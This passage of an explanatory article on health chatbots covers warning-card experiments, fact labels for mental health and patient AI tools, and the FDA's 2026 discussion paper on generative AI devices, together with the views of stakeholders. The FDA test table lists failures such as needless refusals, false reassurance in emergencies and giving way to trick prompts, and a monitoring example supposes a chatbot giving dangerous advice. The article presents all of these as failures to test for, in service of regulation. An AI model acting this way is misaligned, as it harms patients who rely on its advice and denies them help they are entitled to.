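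Newer models tend to be more accurate, so the decline in disclaimers does not show that chatbots became less safe overall. The decline also excludes notices that an app displays around the conversation. Like the blanket warning in the earlier example of 100 patients, a disclaimer on every answer would not help a reader decide which answers to doubt. But a person who pastes in a chest X-ray and gets a fluent diagnosis now has one fewer reminder that nobody qualified has checked it.

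### Alternatives to "AI can make mistakes"

Zhou and colleagues tested whether more informative warnings work better than the usual short one. In an experiment published in November 2026, they recruited 500 people online, all members of the public rather than clinicians, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group saw only a generic disclaimer in a simulated chatbot. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards described either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how the models produce them.

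Each card stayed on screen for at least five seconds before participants said how important the risk was and whether they already knew about it. Everyone then read the same five scripted conversations, on diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Finally, participants rated their trust in chatbots for health information, compared chatbots with ordinary web search, and rated their confidence in deciding when to rely on AI.

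The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted chatbots more than the average person who read the cards did. Health-specific cards lowered trust further. The main findings include no similar effect for the explanations of how models work.

However, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their effect on confidence depended on the reader:

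- People who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards than with the disclaimer alone.
- People who knew less about AI lost more trust but gained no confidence.
- People who like analytical thinking less were less confident after reading the cards.

The cards were still useful for the people who knew least. With only the generic disclaimer, those people trusted chatbots more than better-informed participants did, and the cards narrowed that gap. The study measured AI knowledge with only two questions, so the result by AI knowledge warrants caution.

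The effect also varied by task. After reading the cards, people's preference between chatbots and web search shifted for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but they still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. A warning about false medical facts may seem irrelevant to someone who mainly wants company.

The experiment cannot show whether anyone made better decisions, because participants did not have to accept or reject correct or incorrect answers. Lower confidence might be appropriate for someone who had been too sure. The experiment cannot show whether the generic disclaimer has any effect either, because every group saw some kind of warning. The people who read cards also had to stop and reflect, which may account for some of the difference. Few app users would put up with doing that for every question.

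### Labels for mental health tools

Some people turn to chatbots when they are least able to judge the answers. In *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 12% for teenagers who use AI companions for emotional or mental health support. They designed a label for AI mental health products through a committee of the American Psychiatric Association.

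The label has eight sections: identifying information, intended use, warnings, risks and limitations, model information, clinical evidence, accessibility, and privacy. Several fields address dangers that a general clinical label might not cover. The developer must say whether the tool is suitable for people with serious mental illness, whether anyone should use it in a crisis, and where to find help if the tool can't handle the crisis. If no research supports the product, the developer must say so rather than leave the field empty, which would be ambiguous.

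Moon and colleagues want the main layer to be readable at a US sixth-grade level, with technical details available separately for clinicians. But they mark only seven of the 40 fields in their outline as mainly for clinicians. That leaves 33 for patients, compared with 31 source attributes in the repealed US rule.

The field for risks of harm also mixes evidence about the product with evidence about its wider category. It covers harms from "this type of technology", so a developer could fill it with general findings about chatbots and never say whether anyone had tested its own chatbot. Separate entries for each would fix this.

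A label is also poorly suited to an emergency. Someone considering suicide is unlikely to open the warnings section first, so the software needs to recognize the danger during the conversation and direct the person to help. The label could report how often the software did so in tests.

Moon and colleagues refined the label using questions from a 2025 conference audience, feedback from an ethics committee and an informal survey at a webinar. They have not yet formally tested whether patients or clinicians understand it. Use of the label would be voluntary, and the team acknowledges that developers may not want to publish unfavorable information or may lack the expertise to measure it.

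### Labels for patients

Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, showed 18 heart patients a different design, phone-sized labels for two hypothetical products. One was a smartwatch app to detect an irregular heartbeat, and the other was a tool to predict low blood pressure during surgery. Each label opened with a summary and linked to screens on topics such as warnings, accuracy, limitations, clinicians' recommendations and regulatory status.

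The patients wanted more detailed information about the AI as part of their normal care. They also gave weight to outside approval, such as review by a regulator, which is understandable because most patients can't evaluate a validation study themselves. But the FDA has cleared many devices without evidence that they improve patients' health, so a prominent "FDA cleared" label could reassure patients more than the evidence justifies.

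The summary for the smartwatch app has a similar weakness. It reports 84% accuracy in a study of 400,000 people, but that figure is of little help in interpreting an alert for a person who probably has a normal heartbeat. The designers handled missing evidence better, with the plain statement "This device has not been evaluated in the real world."

Yoo and colleagues collected opinions and did not test whether patients understood the labels or made different choices after reading them. Each product also had a single task. A label for a general-purpose chatbot would need to list the health tasks it has been tested on and state clearly if no regulator has reviewed it for any of them.

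### The FDA's consultation

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

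The agency suggests judging risk on two scales. One runs from giving information, through directing the user toward an action, to acting alone. The other measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. In the agency's examples, as reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only supplies information in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive, so it would not lower the product's risk rating.

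Since nobody can test every conversation, the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach", loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first put the finished product, and not just the underlying model, through standard tests of up to ten abilities. Several of them concern limits:

| Ability | What the tests would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | False reassurance and delay, but also sending too many people for urgent care |
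| Staying within scope | Giving way to trick prompts or emotional pressure, or drifting off task in a long conversation; needless refusals also count as failures |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Reliability | Different answers when testers repeat or reword a question |
| Performance across groups | Worse results for some dialects, accents or levels of literacy |

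The maker would then test the product in more realistic conditions, which could mean anything from running it on past cases to a prospective study with patients, depending on the risk.

These tests address the weaknesses of single-task methods more directly than a benchmark average does, but a pass would be less informative for a chatbot than for a doctor. If a doctor calculates ten drug doses correctly, an examiner can reasonably expect similar skill on the eleventh. A language model might fail on the eleventh for reasons no examiner would anticipate, such as an unusual way of writing the units. Clinicians would therefore still need the results for each ability.

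A hospital might not see those results. The FDA also suggests that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily send it confidential files, which makers of medical products could then cite in their applications. Innolitics reports that the files could include the model's known failures in health care and the developer's promises to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorize the model for any medical use. If the failures stay confidential, clinicians will not learn of them unless the product's maker puts them on its label.

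### More monitoring in exchange for less testing

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this, arguing that a study before launch examines one version at one time, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The company sells services to makers of such products, but its argument is persuasive for models that change every few months.

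When monitoring replaces testing, patients may be harmed before anyone finds a problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations. Clinicians who review 300 random conversations have only a 26% chance of seeing an example, and they would need to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the chatbot had handled 100,000 conversations by then, about 100 people would have received dangerous advice. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for testing when errors are mild or easy to reverse.

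Lenz writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this trade in practice, although earlier guidance allowed for it. Lenz also points out a more basic gap, which is that the agency discusses how to measure performance but does not explain how a maker should decide what result is good enough when acceptable answers can vary.

### What doctors, companies and critics want

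Provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for their generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight. On October 29, the AMA also published a framework for dividing responsibility for clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

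Doctors have an obvious interest in making developers liable, but their argument for it is strong where only the developer has the relevant information, such as what changed in the latest model. The argument is weaker when a hospital uses a chatbot for a task the developer has excluded, or removes a human check the developer requires. The hardest cases involve a developer that promotes its model's scores on health benchmarks while its terms exclude medical use. That developer arguably should not be able to avoid liability through the exclusion alone.

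Business groups accept risk-based regulation but object to parts of the FDA's plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the agency to test specific tasks and to avoid the word "competency", which could imply that software has general, humanlike ability. It asks for evaluations that show where a system is reliable, where it is not, and what remains uncertain. A clinical label should give much the same information. The request is also close to the FDA's own proposal, under which the agency would choose tests to match each product's intended use.

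The Chamber also agrees that "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, but it wants clear criteria for judging how directive advice is. It fears that small differences in how a maker describes a product could lead to very different requirements. It also argues that the FDA should not presume that tools for patients are riskier than tools for clinicians. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a drug dose today, but who uses the tool should still count, because a patient is usually less able than a doctor to spot a wrong answer.

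Before the consultation, device makers and radiologists disagreed about how the FDA should regulate generative AI. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, a device industry group, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. Healthcare Dive reports that AdvaMed, in comments on monitoring AI devices, warned that new rules duplicating existing ones could harm safety and innovation.

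Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a chatbot that examines and treats patients could fall outside both systems.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, notes that the FDA has not said which chatbot functions count as devices. Whether a general-purpose chatbot's functions count determines whether any of the proposed tests would apply to it. The firm expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

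Until then, a hospital can set a narrower scope than the developer's. For example, it could approve a chatbot for summarizing discharge letters, test a fixed version on its own letters, and tell staff that it has not tested any other use. It would need to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.
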